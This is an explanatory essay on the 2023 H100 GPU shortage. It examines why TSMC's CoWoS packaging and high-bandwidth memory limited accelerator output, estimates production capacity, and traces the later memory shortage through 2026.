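# The 2023 GPU shortage and the prediction that chip supply would cap frontier AI training

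## The H100 shortage in brief

In the 2023 GPU shortage, demand for Nvidia's H100, then the leading chip for training large AI models, far exceeded supply for about a year. The shortage followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and eased in early 2024. The big cloud companies rationed access to their machines, start-ups joined waiting lists of up to a year, and some observers concluded that a lack of chips would stop the largest AI models from growing. Nvidia designs the H100, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it. The main bottleneck in 2023 was packaging, a late step in which TSMC joins the chip to its memory.

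### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The most common are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres. A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly as the model processes a large amount of text. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of the operations do not depend on one another's results. A chip that does thousands of them at once therefore finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor, which does only a few at a time. Running the trained model for users, called inference, uses the same kind of arithmetic, so the same chips can do both.

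The H100 began shipping in autumn 2022 and replaced the A100, on which OpenAI had trained and run ChatGPT. Nvidia (2023) announced the H100's arrival at the cloud companies in March and advertised training nine times as fast as on the A100, a figure that relies on storing numbers in a coarse eight-bit format. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), a widely circulated essay from that August, put the gain at about 2.3 times for training with the more usual sixteen-bit numbers. Even the lower figure gave buyers a reason to switch, since one researcher told Pascal that an H100 cost only one and a half to two times as much as an A100. Single cards sold for around $30,000, and a server holding eight H100s for $300,000 to $380,000. Pascal drew on anonymous executives and engineers and labelled many of his numbers as guesses, so they are best read as the industry's rough estimates at the time.

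Google had designed its own accelerator, the TPU, and AMD sold GPUs that could in principle do the same work as Nvidia's. But most AI software ran on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a cloud executive told Pascal that if a company spent months adapting its code to AMD's chips, a competitor could reach the market first.

### How to measure a training run

The unit of training is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, which comes from a short multiplication:

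total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip sustains × seconds of training

Nvidia rated its eight-H100 machine at 32 petaflops with eight-bit numbers, or 4 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second for each chip. Real training runs are much slower, because they mostly use more precise numbers and because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from other chips. If a chip sustains a tenth of the rated speed, it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, and ten thousand such chips complete about 3.5 × 10²⁵. One chip would need about 2,700 years to do the same work, so a developer of large models needs thousands of chips for months. The chips must also be in one place with fast links between them, because they exchange results throughout the run.

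A developer with half the chips can reach the same total compute by training for twice as long, so a shortage delays a training run of a given size before it makes the run impossible. In practice, developers can extend training only so far, because a company that trains one model for a year ties up its chips while competitors release newer models.

Training runs in 2023 varied widely in scale. By Pascal's count, the makers of Falcon-40B, a freely downloadable model, used 384 A100s. The start-up Inflection used about 3,500 H100s for a model in the class of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 10,000 to 25,000 A100s. The GPT-4 range is a press estimate, since OpenAI published no figure. A frontier training run is one of the largest carried out up to its date, a definition that includes GPT-4's run but not Falcon-40B's.

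### The three inputs to an H100

The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and TSMC makes it on one of its advanced production lines. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of memory chips placed right beside the logic die so that data moves quickly between the two. The South Korean firm SK Hynix supplied most of the H100's HBM. CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") is the TSMC process that joins the logic die and the HBM stacks in one package. They sit on top of an interposer, a thin layer that carries signals between them.

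An H100 needs all three, so the scarcest of them, which economists call the binding constraint, limits the number of finished chips. Until its supply grows, more of the other two doesn't increase output. In 2023 the binding constraint was CoWoS, as TSMC's chairman explained in an interview relayed by HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly Explains Why It Can't Keep Up*. HBM was the next tightest.

### From ChatGPT to the return of scarcity

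OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and chip production could not rise quickly to meet the demand that followed. An H100 took about six months to make and get ready for sale, according to an estimate that Pascal heard in conversation and could not confirm. If that is right, most of the chips on sale in the spring of 2023 had entered production before anyone knew how popular chatbots would be.

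In early April 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were limiting customers' access to AI servers, and that some customers faced waits of months. Bourne (2023), in *Big cloud server shortage could slow generative AI's breakneck pace*, reported that Nvidia was two to three months behind on new orders for cloud chips. At this stage people mostly blamed poor forecasting. IT Brew's *Major cloud providers can't keep up with demand for AI hardware* (2023) reported the view that chipmakers had failed to foresee the rush and that the supply chain might be sound. According to *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage*, a news digest from the same month, some cloud companies had ordered too late. Google Cloud, which offered its own TPUs, said it was meeting nearly all of its customers' demand.

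Public alarm peaked in August. A New York Times story, which the Deccan Herald reprinted as *The desperate hunt for AI boom's most indispensable prize*, described waiting lists of almost a year at some cloud companies. One founder of a drug-discovery start-up was asking friends for 64 GPUs for six hours at a time, and could not find them. Two months earlier, Inflection had announced that it had acquired 22,000 H100s. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft had added GPUs to the risk factors in its annual report. In the same article, Charlie Boyle, who ran Nvidia's DGX server business, objected to the phrase "GPU shortage" because the industry lacked "some component on the board, not the GPU itself". His point fits TSMC's account of the packaging hold-up fairly well, though it made little difference to customers, who could not use a logic die without the other parts.

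By February 2024 the shortage had eased, but only partly. The bank UBS estimated that the wait between ordering an H100 and receiving it had fallen from between eight and eleven months to three or four, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*. Some companies that had bought large quantities were reselling them, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024). But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still had to explain to investors that month how the company decided how much of its scarce supply each customer could buy, as Robison (2024) reported in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*.

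Scarcity returned in 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in April that even Nvidia's researchers could not get all the GPUs they wanted (*Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*), and Chen (2026) again described tight CoWoS capacity in July (*TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*).

### The size of the demand shock

Nvidia's accounts show how suddenly the market changed. Nvidia (2023) reported data-centre revenue of $4.28 billion, a record, for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2023. For the quarter that ended on 30 July, Nvidia (2023) reported $10.32 billion, an increase of 141 percent. Data-centre revenue then reached $14.51 billion in the quarter that ended on 29 October. The May–July jump was larger than Nvidia had expected. In May it had told investors to expect total revenue of about $11 billion for that quarter, including gaming and other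 lines, and the actual total was $13.51 billion.

Revenue is price times volume, so these figures do not mean that Nvidia shipped 2.4 times as many chips in the July quarter as in the April quarter. At the price ratio that Pascal's researcher gave, a customer who switched from A100s to the same number of H100s would have paid 1.5 or 2 times as much. Data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment, whose sales almost doubled over the year to July, as Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the August call with investors (MarketBeat, *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*). Still, price and networking are unlikely to fully explain a 141 percent rise in a single quarter. Nvidia must have been shipping many more accelerators by the summer, when complaints about the shortage were loudest.

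Revenue also doesn't measure demand during a shortage, because it leaves out unfilled orders. Pascal estimated total demand at about 432,000 H100s, worth some $15 billion, by adding up what the main buyers might want. He warned that the sum counted some chips twice, once for the cloud company that would buy them and once for the customer that would rent them. He also wrote that some companies were inflating orders by requesting chips they did not yet need, because they expected to find none later.

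Demand stayed high after the first rush. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 25 times the figure for early 2023.

### The question for frontier models

A market-wide chip shortage need not limit the largest training runs. Elon Musk guessed in 2023 that GPT-5 might need 30,000 to 50,000 H100s. If only half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for May to July came from H100s, at the $35,000 apiece that Pascal used in his calculation, Nvidia would have sold nearly 150,000 of them that quarter, about three times the top of Musk's range. A company with enough money and a good place in the queue could therefore have assembled a record-breaking cluster during the shortage, while start-ups went without.

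OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company was short of capacity for both training and inference, and that he would add capacity for inference if he had to choose. The delays he described affected product features, namely longer inputs, image handling and customized models. Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, thought the shortage was also restricting model training in ways that outsiders could not see.

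The argument that chip supply would cap frontier training is stronger over longer periods. If each new frontier model needs several times as many FLOP as the last, its developer needs more chips, faster chips or more time, so a fixed supply of accelerators would eventually stop the growth however favourably Nvidia treated its best customers. Whether supply was close to fixed depends on supply elasticity, which is how strongly the quantity supplied responds to price over a stated period. TSMC could add almost no packaging capacity within a few weeks at any price, but over two or three years it and the memory makers could install new equipment and open new buildings. A forecaster in the summer of 2023 had to judge which of these periods mattered for the next generation of models. Did the limited supply of chips in fact cap the size of frontier training runs? If not, was that because the largest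 developers got the chips first, or because production grew quickly enough?

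## How an H100 is made and why packaging was the tightest step

In 2023 TSMC could have made several times as many H100 logic dies as it could package. Weak sales of phones and PCs had left much of its logic equipment idle, while orders for AI chips had filled its packaging lines.

### From wafer to server

An H100 starts as part of a silicon wafer 300 mm across. At Fab 18, a factory in Tainan, TSMC builds dozens of identical logic dies on the wafer, layer by layer. It uses 4N, a process customised for Nvidia and in the same family as N5, TSMC's standard "five-nanometre" process. (The nanometre figure names a generation of technology, not a measurement on the chip.) *AI Capacity Constraints*, a 2023 report by Patel, Xie and Wong for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the area of each die as 814 mm², about the size of a large postage stamp.

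TSMC then tests the dies and cuts them from the wafer. In the CoWoS step, it places each good die on an interposer beside six smaller pieces of silicon. On the version of the H100 that goes into eight-GPU boards, five of these are 16-gigabyte HBM stacks, for a total of 80 gigabytes of memory. The sixth is a blank that supports the package. The interposer sits on a package substrate, a thin board whose contacts connect the package to the rest of the computer.

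After more tests, Nvidia sends the packages to Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer that builds each one into a module. Wistron, also Taiwanese, mounts eight modules on a board with cooling and four NVSwitch chips, which pass data between the GPUs. Nvidia sells the tested board to server makers, which add ordinary processors, storage, networking and power supplies. The finished server then goes to a data centre.

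*Nvidia's Ramp* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2023) explains the accounts of companies in the supply chain with an example that uses invented dates and exaggerates how long each step usually takes. In the example, Nvidia places an order in March and sells the finished boards in July, four to five months after production starts. The server maker Super Micro books its sale as late as October, and the cloud company CoreWeave starts renting out the machines in November.

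A closer breakdown of the middle of the process comes from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation that this research organisation published for its dataset on chip components. Together the two sources give a rough timetable:

| Stage | Who does it | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Making the logic wafer | TSMC | 2 to 3 months |
| Testing and cutting the wafer | TSMC | 1 to 4 weeks |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and tests | TSMC, then Foxconn and Wistron | about 2 months |
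| Building, shipping and installing the server | Server maker and cloud company | up to 3 or 4 months |

The time for the logic wafer is inferred by subtracting the ten weeks that Epoch AI puts between a completed wafer and the sale of the accelerator from the four to five months. Other Epoch AI documents place logic production earlier, at 12 weeks before sale in its *FAQ* and about 16 in a data note on chip supply in 2025. On any of these figures, an H100 takes most of half a year to go from blank wafer to server maker, which is close to the six months that Pascal heard in 2023.

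### Why the memory needs an interposer

A processor exchanges data with its memory over many parallel wires. An ordinary DDR5 module, the memory in recent PCs and servers, has 64 data wires, while a single HBM stack has 1,024. The H100's five stacks therefore need 5,120 data wires to the logic die, plus wires for power and control. Neither a circuit board nor a package substrate can hold wires packed this densely. The wires must also be short. They run for millimetres between HBM and the logic die, compared with centimetres for other memory, which greatly reduces the energy used per bit.

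Stacking the memory directly on top of the logic die would make the wires shorter still, but Patel and colleagues ruled this out for HBM because of heat and cost. The interposer is the compromise, and because it is made of silicon, TSMC can print wires on it with the same kind of equipment it uses for chips.

*AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) described how TSMC makes this kind of interposer, which has no transistors. TSMC etches deep, narrow holes partway through a blank wafer, coats them with insulation and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, will carry power and signals between the chips above and the substrate below. TSMC then adds several layers of copper wiring on top of the wafer to link the logic die to the memory, and finishes with tiny copper pillars capped in solder.

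The remaining steps follow the order in the name, chip on wafer on substrate. TSMC places tested logic dies and HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer and heats it until the solder joins them. It fills the gaps with resin to protect the joints, then encases the chips in more resin. Next it turns the wafer over and grinds the interposer down to about 100 micrometres, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper, which exposes the copper in the holes. It adds larger solder bumps to the copper, cuts the wafer into separate packages and solders each one to its substrate.

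A fault at this stage is expensive because TSMC has to throw away the logic die and the memory along with the failed package. Packaging contractors such as ASE and Amkor offered similar services, but a mistake on a large package could cost them hundreds or thousands of dollars in other companies' chips, and they earned nothing from making those chips. Analysts cited by Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, gave this risk as a reason the contractors were slow to expand. The contractors also had to buy their interposers from a chipmaker, whereas TSMC made its own.

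### The reticle limit and the three kinds of CoWoS

A lithography machine prints a chip's pattern on the wafer one rectangle at a time, and the rectangle can measure at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². Engineers call this maximum the reticle limit, after the plate that holds the pattern. The H100's logic die takes up 95 percent of that area.

The interposer has to be much larger because it also holds the memory. Epoch AI assumes that an HBM stack measures 11 by 11 mm. Six pieces of that size add 726 mm², so the silicon on top of the interposer covers about 1,540 mm², not counting gaps. TSMC gets past the limit by stitching exposures together. The machine prints one part of the interposer, moves the wafer, and prints the next part right beside it so that the wires join at the boundary.

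TSMC developed its first interposer at twice the reticle limit with the chip designer Broadcom, Casas reported. The interposer measured about 1,700 mm² and had room for six HBM stacks, about what an H100 needs. By mid-2023 TSMC had reached up to 3.5 times the limit for AMD's MI300 accelerator. TSMC now plans to reach 14 times the limit before the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware.

The H100 uses CoWoS-S, in which the interposer is a single piece of silicon. In mid-2023 this was the only version of CoWoS that TSMC produced in high volume. The thin silicon can crack or peel apart during production, and the risk grows with the size of the interposer. TSMC had announced no CoWoS-S interposer larger than four times the reticle limit.

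CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of copper wiring in an organic material. It costs less but can't hold as many connections. AMD originally designed the MI300 for CoWoS-R, and Patel and colleagues believed that warping and heat problems forced AMD to switch to CoWoS-S.

CoWoS-L also has an organic interposer, but TSMC embeds small silicon bridges in it where chips need the densest links. Nvidia moved to CoWoS-L for Blackwell, the generation of accelerators after the H100, to connect two logic dies that exchange 10 terabytes of data a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. Blackwell's size was another reason for the change. SemiAnalysis noted in an analysis of Blackwell's costs that larger pieces of silicon are much harder to handle, so more of the packages fail.

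TSMC can move only some of its capacity between these versions. CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L share the machines that place chips, cut wafers and attach substrates, but their interposers need different materials and processes, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the American think tank IFP. This flexibility was of little use in 2023 because almost all the work was already CoWoS-S.

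### Why logic had slack and packaging did not

In July 2023, Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC was using less than 70 percent of its N5 capacity. Demand had fallen for PCs, smartphones and non-AI data-centre chips. Nvidia had no trouble getting extra wafers because 4N production shared a factory with N5.

AI chips were a small part of what these lines produced. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated from TSMC's revenue that the company was making about 130,000 N5-family wafers a month in late 2023. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship at most two million H100s in 2024, which would need about 71,000 wafers, or about 5 percent of a year's production at that rate.

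Nvidia used TSMC's idle lines to stockpile H100 wafers, ordering large numbers long before TSMC could package them. TSMC stored the almost finished wafers in what the industry calls a die bank. Making them early kept TSMC's machines busier. Nvidia got slightly better prices because it had committed to buying the finished product later, and the unfinished wafers stayed on TSMC's books until then.

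The die bank also meant that TSMC could turn extra packaging capacity into extra H100s fairly quickly, because it did not need to start with blank wafers. If Epoch AI's estimate of eight weeks from packaging to sale is right, a new packaging line using stored dies could add to Nvidia's sales about two months after it started work, rather than four or five.

CoWoS had no comparable spare capacity. Some networking chips, supercomputer processors and a few other products used it, but most of the demand came from AI even before ChatGPT's success, so a slump in phones and PCs freed very little. AI orders had used up that spare capacity by the end of March 2023. Around the middle of the year, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a customer had called within the previous two days to ask for a big increase. Shilov reported that TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told Nikkei in September that the company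 was trying to meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs.

Spare capacity in another TSMC packaging process, used mainly for smartphone chips, helped somewhat in 2023, because TSMC could reuse some of the equipment for a few CoWoS steps, such as plating, grinding and moulding. Buyers could not easily switch to another supplier. Intel and Samsung had their own packaging technologies, but only CoWoS was in high-volume use for accelerators, and TSMC made even Intel's Habana accelerators.

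Packaging remained in tighter supply than logic after the H100. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. Its more detailed documentation gives 87 percent for CoWoS and about 10 percent for logic. Advanced logic wafers became scarce by 2026, but H100 buyers did not face that shortage in 2023.

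### From wafers to H100s

Each H100 needs one logic die, five HBM stacks and one place on a CoWoS wafer. Its output over any period therefore follows a short rule:

output = min(logic, memory, packaging)

The number of H100s that can be made is the smallest of three numbers, each of which is how many H100s the supply of one input would allow. For logic, this is the number of working dies. For memory, it is the number of HBM stacks divided by five, and for packaging, it is the number of good packages TSMC can complete. All three are counted in H100s because wafers and gigabytes can't be compared directly.

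The packaging number comes from a multiplication:

H100s per quarter = wafers per month × 3 × Nvidia's share × packages per wafer × yield

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. For the end of 2023, Epoch AI uses a range of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers per month from Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*. The midpoint is 14,500. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's share of CoWoS at 53.4 percent for 2024. Its dataset starts that year, so applying the same share to the end of 2023 is an assumption. Yield, the proportion of packages that work, is 95 to 99 percent for CoWoS-S, with a midpoint of 97 percent.

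To calculate packages per wafer, Epoch AI estimates the size of the interposer from the logic die and the memory around it, then works out how many interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer whose outer 3 mm are unusable. An H100 interposer of about 50 by 34 mm, or 1,700 mm², has room for the die, three memory sites on each side and narrow gaps. A regular grid on the wafer holds 28 of them. Epoch AI's essay on AI scaling also uses 28 H100s per wafer, but that figure counts working logic dies.

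With these inputs, Nvidia could package about 631,000 H100s a quarter:

14,500 × 3 × 0.534 × 28 × 0.97 ≈ 631,000

The result is about 554,000 if capacity and yield are both at the low end of their ranges, and about 711,000 if both are at the high end.

Logic capacity was far higher. If TSMC's idle N5 lines could have made 39,000 wafers a month, 30 percent of the 130,000 it was producing, they alone would have supplied about 3.3 million H100 dies a quarter at 28 working dies per wafer. That is five times what Nvidia could package. This estimate is probably too low, because more than 60 dies of the H100's size fit on a wafer, and Epoch AI assumes in its documentation that between 50 and 85 percent of advanced logic dies work.

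More logic wafers would therefore not have increased H100 output, but each extra CoWoS wafer could have added about 27 H100s, as long as there was enough memory. Suppliers would have had to deliver about 3.25 million HBM stacks a quarter to fill all of Nvidia's packages at this rate. With only 2.5 million stacks, memory would have become the binding constraint, limiting output to at most 500,000 H100s a quarter.

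### How the result compares with forecasts from 2023

In July 2023 Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia was working up to shipping more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. That is well over twice the rough estimate of nearly 150,000 for May to July. The calculation from year-end capacity gives more than 600,000 a quarter.

Part of the gap comes from how fast TSMC expanded. In mid-2023 the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes reported that CoWoS capacity was 8,000 wafers per month and was planned to reach 11,000 by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*. The research firm TrendForce expected 12,000 by year-end, according to TechPowerUp (2023). Both year-end figures were below the range analysts later settled on.

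Nvidia's share matters about as much. DigiTimes expected Nvidia to use around half of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2024. Wccftech's *TSMC Boosts AI Packaging Capacity To 15,000 Wafers Per Month Says Report*, from late 2023, gives a lower figure of 40 percent. The table below shows the effect of these estimates, with 28 packages per wafer and a 97 percent yield throughout. The two DigiTimes rows apply the one-half share to 2023.

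| Capacity estimate | Wafers per month | Nvidia's share | H100s per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023, DigiTimes via Tom's Hardware | 8,000 | 50% | 326,000 |
| Planned for end-2023, DigiTimes via Tom's Hardware | 11,000 | 50% | 448,000 |
| Late 2023, Wccftech | 15,000 | 40% | 489,000 |
| End-2023, Epoch AI | 14,500 | 53.4% | 631,000 |

The July forecast falls between the first two rows, so it fits what people in the industry expected of TSMC at the time. Shipping 400,000 H100s a quarter takes about 4,900 CoWoS wafers a month. That was more than 60 percent of TSMC's capacity in mid-2023 but about a third by the end of the year.

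The figure of 631,000 is best read as an upper limit on H100 production. Nvidia also needed CoWoS for other accelerators, such as the A800, a version of the older A100 that it sold in China. TSMC didn't reach its year-end capacity until the end of the year, and most packages it started in December would have gone on sale in early 2024. According to Epoch AI, analysts expected shipments of 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. That averages 375,000 to 500,000 a quarter, much closer to the July forecast than to the upper limit. The calculation also assumes that Nvidia could buy enough HBM to fill every package, but HBM was in short supply in 2023 too.

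## High-bandwidth memory as the second limit

In mid-2023 SK Hynix made almost all of the type of HBM that most H100s used. Packaging was still the tighter limit then, but memory became a bigger problem later. By 2026 AI companies were buying so much of it that phones, laptops and games consoles became more expensive.

### How an HBM stack works

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory where computers and phones keep the data they are using. Most H100s use stacks from a generation called HBM3. Each of these stacks has eight 2-gigabyte DRAM dies on top of a base die, which controls the memory. Through-silicon vias, like those in the interposer, connect the dies.

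The amount of data that a stack can move each second is its bandwidth:

bandwidth = data wires × bits per second on each wire ÷ 8

In mid-2023 SK Hynix was producing a new twelve-layer HBM3 stack for AMD's MI300X and an updated H100. Each of the stack's 1,024 data wires carries 5.6 billion bits a second, so one stack can move about 717 gigabytes a second and five can move 3.6 terabytes. A DDR5 module has 64 data wires and moves about 45 gigabytes a second at the same speed per wire.

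An accelerator needs this bandwidth because its logic die can process numbers faster than ordinary memory can deliver them. To produce each new word for one user of a 70-gigabyte language model, the chip has to read nearly the whole model from memory. This takes about a fiftieth of a second with five of the new stacks, but would take more than a second and a half at the speed of a single DDR5 module. A company can use each reading to answer many users, but the logic die still sits idle whenever data arrive too slowly. Engineers call this the memory wall, and Patel and colleagues wrote that it limited training as well as inference.

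AMD had foreseen the problem for video games in 2008. It worked on a solution with SK Hynix, which shipped the first HBM in 2015 for AMD's gaming cards. HBM cost more and barely improved game performance, so AMD went back to cheaper memory for those cards. Nvidia put HBM in a data-centre GPU in 2016 and later became the largest buyer.

### Why stacks are hard to make

The main difficulty is stacking the dies. The manufacturer must align the tiny connections on each die with those on the die below, then bond the layers with heat and pressure. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack, so taller stacks hold more memory but fail more often. At a hypothetical success rate of 98 percent per bond, 0.98⁸, or 85 percent, of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 78 percent of twelve-layer stacks would.

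Ordinary DRAM was plentiful when the H100 shortage began. Memory companies had 31 weeks of inventory in the first quarter of 2023, according to *The Chip Insider*, a newsletter from the semiconductor research firm TechInsights. HBM was scarce at the same time because AI companies already bought most of it, and ordinary memory chips could not replace it.

### The suppliers in 2023 and Micron's promise

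SK Hynix started producing HBM3 in June 2022. A year later, Patel and colleagues estimated its share of the HBM3 market at more than 95 percent and wrote that no other company was shipping HBM3 in volume. Samsung, the largest maker of ordinary memory, expected to start in the second half of 2023. Patel and colleagues had heard that Samsung was offering some accelerator companies favourable deals to win business.

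The American company Micron was furthest behind. It had invested in a rival form of stacked memory, the Hybrid Memory Cube, and switched to HBM only in 2018. In mid-2023 it was still making HBM2E, a generation that SK Hynix had mass-produced since 2020, and was struggling to produce the fastest version. But Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, told investors that Micron would have a much faster successor to HBM3, the industry's current generation, in volume production in early 2024. He also said Micron was aiming for a larger share of the HBM market than it had of the overall DRAM market. Patel and colleagues found the schedule hard to believe and suspected Micron was trying not to look like a loser from AI.

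Micron began shipping its new memory, HBM3E, on schedule. By late 2023 it was in the final stages of getting Nvidia's approval. In Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024), delivered that March, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said that high-volume shipments had begun and that Nvidia would use HBM3E in the H200, the H100's successor. Micron had already sold all the HBM it could make in 2024.

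Micron took longer to gain market share. Mehrotra now expected it to match its general DRAM share in HBM sometime in 2025, a lower target than Sadana's. He forecast several hundred million dollars of HBM revenue for the fiscal year ending in August 2024. Micron later put the whole HBM market at $18 billion for calendar 2024, so its early share was probably no more than about 5 percent. Patel and colleagues were therefore wrong about the date but right that SK Hynix would stay ahead. In 2026 SK Hynix still had more than half of the HBM market, according to Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*.

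Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) reported $10 billion in annual revenue from HBM and two other kinds of server memory combined, more than five times the previous year's figure. According to S&P Global (2026), Micron began shipping the next generation, HBM4, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in March 2026.

### How much HBM supply grew

Micron estimated that the HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. In its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), it forecast that the market would reach about $100 billion in 2028, two years earlier than it had expected. These figures combine price and volume. Epoch AI's estimate of the share of HBM that four chip designers took in 2025 does too, because it measures supply in dollars.

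The HBM market grew by 94 percent in dollars between 2024 and 2025, and most of that growth probably came from extra memory rather than higher prices. Nearly all HBM goes into CoWoS packages, so packaging capacity is a rough guide to memory volume. TSMC's average CoWoS capacity about doubled over the same period, based on the year-end figures that Epoch AI uses.

More memory does not mean proportionally more accelerators, because chip designers used larger stacks to put more memory in each one. An H100 stack holds 16 gigabytes, and by March 2024 Micron was sending customers samples of a twelve-layer HBM3E stack that held 36. Micron said that Nvidia's Blackwell systems would contain a third more HBM3E, and described this as part of a steady trend.

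In 2026, dollar figures became a much worse guide to the quantity of memory. 박 (2026) reported in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, a Korean news article, that Micron had contracts for most of its 2027 HBM and expected much higher prices for it. Micron's $100 billion forecast for 2028 could therefore come true with far less memory than the company originally expected.

### What HBM takes from ordinary memory

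Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E needs about three times as much wafer capacity as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits on the same generation of manufacturing process. It expected a higher ratio for HBM4. The vertical connections take up space on every die, and each failed stack wastes good dies along with the bad one.

If a factory moves 10 percent of its wafers from DDR5 to HBM, its DDR5 output falls by 10 percent. HBM replaces only a third of the lost bits, so total output falls by nearly 7 percent. At that ratio, one 36-gigabyte HBM stack uses the wafer capacity of 108 gigabytes of DDR5, enough for almost seven laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

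The glut hid this effect in 2023, but it also led memory companies to cut back. Micron expected to end its 2024 fiscal year with over 10 percent less DRAM wafer capacity than at its 2022 peak, because it had moved equipment from older processes to newer ones instead of buying more. It believed other companies had done the same. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, had been about 1 percent in the quarter that ended in November 2023, and Mehrotra promised to keep investment low until profits recovered. The market research firm IDC (2026) names both this deliberate restraint and AI demand as causes of the later shortage.

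### The shortage of 2026

In December 2025 Micron said it could not meet demand in any part of its market. It expected limited supply to hold growth in the industry's DRAM bit shipments to about 20 percent in 2026. Data centres were on course to take about 70 percent of the world's memory output that year, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, by the American think tank CSIS.

Prices rose far more than output. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip went from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. DRAM sales exceeded $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* on the Russian technology site MegaObzor. By Micron's account, the DRAM market was worth less than $100 billion in all of 2024. The companies were nowhere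 near making eight times as much memory per quarter, so most of the increase must have come from price.

Consumers bore part of the cost. Apple raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500, and an Xbox cost a third more than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. Small manufacturers fared worse. Framework, a PC maker, reduced the memory in machines that customers had already ordered after its suppliers backed out of their agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that Micron's phone and PC division was its only division to ship less memory in the quarter ending in August 2026 than in the previous quarter.

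That division also had Micron's highest operating margin, 88 percent, compared with 76 percent for the division that sells memory to cloud companies. Ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that HBM was no longer the obvious use for a wafer. This is consistent with 박's article, which reports that Micron expected higher HBM prices to narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM. To keep memory makers producing HBM, accelerator companies now had to pay enough to compete with buyers of laptop memory. Nvidia had not faced this competition in 2023, because ordinary memory was cheap.

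### What "60 percent of demand" means

In April 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that suppliers were "raising DRAM production at a pace that will meet only about 60% of demand", as quoted in Mujtaba's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027*. The figure therefore covers all DRAM. Maruccia applied it to HBM alone, which the quoted sentence does not support.

It probably does not mean that 40 percent of demand will go unmet, either. Nikkei reported that production had to grow by 12 percent a year to close the gap, while the research firm Counterpoint expected only 7.5 percent. Dividing 7.5 by 12 gives about 60 percent. But two years of growth at the lower rate would leave output at 92 percent of the required level:

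1.075² ÷ 1.12² ≈ 0.92

Planned expansion most likely covers about 60 percent of the expansion needed. One sentence in ZDNet Korea's *메모리 대란, 최소 2027년까지 계속된다*, a Korean account of the Nikkei story, supports this reading because it compares the *increase* in production with demand, but another puts total supply at about 60 percent of demand, so the confusion spread quickly. The 7.5 percent may also count wafers rather than bits, which would explain why it is so far below Micron's 20 percent.

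Unfilled orders suggest a worse shortage. The head of Micron's Japanese subsidiary said in November 2026 that customers were getting about half of the DRAM they requested, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*. But requests are a poor measure of need in a shortage, because memory buyers have the same reason to inflate their orders as H100 buyers had in 2023.

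### How long the shortage could last

SK Hynix's finance chief said in October 2026 that the company expects the memory shortage to continue through 2030. Its chief executive had already predicted that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Samsung also expects 2027 to be worse than 2026, and the shortage to last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Micron told investors that it could not see when supply and demand would balance. These companies know their own orders better than anyone else, but they also benefit from gloomy forecasts, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices.

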